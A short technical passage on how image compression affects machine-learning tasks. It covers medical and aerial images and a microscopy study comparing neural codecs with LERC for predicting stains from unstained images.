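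Medical images combine these difficulties, because the sign of a disease may be a small pattern in a very large picture. Mentzer and Montanari expect such tasks to depend more on bytes per image than their food photograph task did. Their aerial task, which counted only objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, had the largest $\beta$ of the three.

Learned codecs may reduce the loss in microscopy. *Deep-learning-based image compression for microscopy images* tests compression on a network that predicts what a stain would reveal from an unstained image. With two-dimensional inputs, predictions from images compressed by neural networks were about as structurally similar to the true stain as predictions from raw images, and more similar than predictions from images compressed by older methods. However, images compressed by an older method, LERC, gave the predictions that correlated best with those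 from raw images. The experiment compressed only the images given to the network after training, so it does not establish how well a network would learn from compressed images.
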